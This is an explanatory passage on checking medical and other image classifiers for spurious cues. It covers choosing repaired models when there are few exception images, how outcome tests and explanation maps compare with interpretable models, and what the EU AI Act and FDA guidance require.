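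### Choosing a repaired model with few exceptions

Developers usually try many settings for each repair method and keep the model that does best on validation images. The most important of these images are the exceptions, where the cue points to the wrong class. In the comparison above, every dataset except the ovarian follicles had only two validation images in each minority group, so one image changed that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over four groups by 12.5.

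A bad model can pass such a test by luck. If a model is right half the time on each of two minority groups, it has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four images correctly. Among five such models with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 28%, and among 20 it is 72%. A sound model that is right 90% of the time has a 34% chance of making at least one mistake on the four images, and the developers might then discard it.

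This problem occurred in the comparison. For one version of the blond-hair task, P-ClArC had the highest validation accuracy when applied at the first layer, but applying it at the sixth layer gave the best result on the large test set. On the follicle images, the chosen P-ClArC model reached 76.6%, while a version that differed only in how it calculated the direction would have reached 81.1%. Group DRO gave steadier results, probably in part because it had fewer settings to try.

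Errors in the group labels led to a worse choice of model. When the researchers used labels from SpRAy instead of the true ones, RR-ClArC's accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the unrepaired model's 72.5%. Choosing a model by its validation accuracy was then no better than choosing one at random.

The best remedy is to collect more exceptions and keep some of them out of the repair for testing. About 60 per group are enough to measure an accuracy near 80% to within 10 points. Searching the existing collection can help only if it contains exceptions. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a way to search without group labels, by flagging training images that a finished model classifies only precariously. It flagged 462 of the waterbird images, and checking those by hand would turn up 169 exceptions, or 70.4% of the total.

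### Would outcome tests or interpretable models be better?

Some researchers think deployers should not rely on explanations at all. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods cannot deliver the trust and transparency people expect of them in medicine, and recommend thorough testing inside and outside the original hospital. Babic and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, caution against requiring opaque models to come with explanations produced by a second method. They call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better (quoted in Health Exec, *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*).

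These objections are strongest when a doctor reads an explanation as the reason for one patient's diagnosis. They are weaker against a review that uses maps only to decide what to test, because a misleading map then only wastes some tests. Testing outcomes can also expose a fault that nobody has thought of, which no explanation can do. In the invented X-ray review, the accuracy test showed a drop that the tag could not fully explain.

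However, an outcome test misses any cue that works equally well at the old site and the new one. Suppose hospitals X-ray 70% of pneumonia patients in bed but only 20% of other patients, and a model detects only whether the patient was in bed. If half the patients have pneumonia, the model is right 75% of the time at every hospital that follows this practice. If a hospital starts to X-ray everyone in bed, the model's accuracy there drops to 50%.

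DeGrave and colleagues make the same argument about their COVID-19 networks. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes world-induced from sampling-induced correlations, which suggests when an outcome test is most likely to miss a shortcut. If the correlation comes from sampling, as with a tag that one hospital prints, a model that relies on it should do worse elsewhere, and an outcome test will probably expose it. If the correlation exists in the world, the test may miss it. Waterbirds are on water nearly everywhere, so testing in another country may not expose a model that relies on the water.

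New test sites also have to differ from the training sites in ways that expose the fault. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on X-rays from a single region of Spain, with positive and negative images both coming from that region. They expected this data to contain fewer spurious correlations, but these networks also did well on held-out images and badly on outside ones. A test at another hospital in the same region might have missed the fault.

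Another proposal is to replace opaque models with interpretable ones, whose calculation people can follow for every input. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019, arguing that high-stakes decisions should not depend on explanations of black boxes. The case is strong for data in tables, where a short list of rules can be both accurate and readable, but images are harder to handle this way. According to *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, a substantial proportion of the AI-based devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared or approved use opaque models, perhaps because people consider them more accurate for tasks such as image recognition.

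Interpretable models are not always less accurate, since the patch-based face system of Ozturk and colleagues did better than leading conventional systems. An interpretable model can still rely on a tag, but a reviewer can see the tag's weight directly instead of inferring it from maps. Someone still has to look and decide whether the tag is legitimate.

The sensible rule for deploying an opaque image model is to require outcome tests at several sites and use explanations to choose further tests. A problem suggested by an explanation can count against the system once an intervention test confirms it, but a clean-looking map is never a reason to deploy.

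### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a marked-up copy of the Act showing this year's amendments. Three of the Act's articles are directly relevant to explanations.

- **Article 13 (transparency)** requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state its accuracy and known limitations and, where applicable, what it can provide to help explain its output.
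- **Article 14 (human oversight)** requires a design that lets people interpret the output correctly, disregard it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the experiments with doctors showed to be a real risk.
- **Article 86 (explanation of individual decisions)** gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. It must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

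None of these articles requires an attribution map or any other specific method, and none limits how much a system may rely on a spurious cue. Article 86 requires less than a local explanation, because a deployer can describe a system's role without knowing which pixels led to its output.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. For the uses listed in Annex III, which include some biometric systems, FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028. The postponement covers the classification rules and the duties in Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a different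 chapter but depends on that classification, so it is unclear whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

The later date would normally apply to a chest X-ray system, because it is a medical device. Article 86 covers only Annex III systems, so it would usually give patients no right to an explanation when a chest X-ray system misreads their X-ray. The amending regulation also allows the European Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where laws specific to that type of product already give equal protection.

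The regulation extends to deployers a narrow permission to process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This change should make reviews easier. Comparing accuracy between ethnic groups, for example, requires data on ethnicity, which deployers may otherwise have no legal basis to use.

In January 2025, the US FDA published nonbinding draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit when they seek permission to sell devices with AI-enabled software, including evidence of performance and information about bias and transparency. The FDA has cleared many devices that use opaque models, which shows that it does not require interpretability, so a hospital that buys a cleared device still has to test for itself whether the device relies on the hospital's tags.
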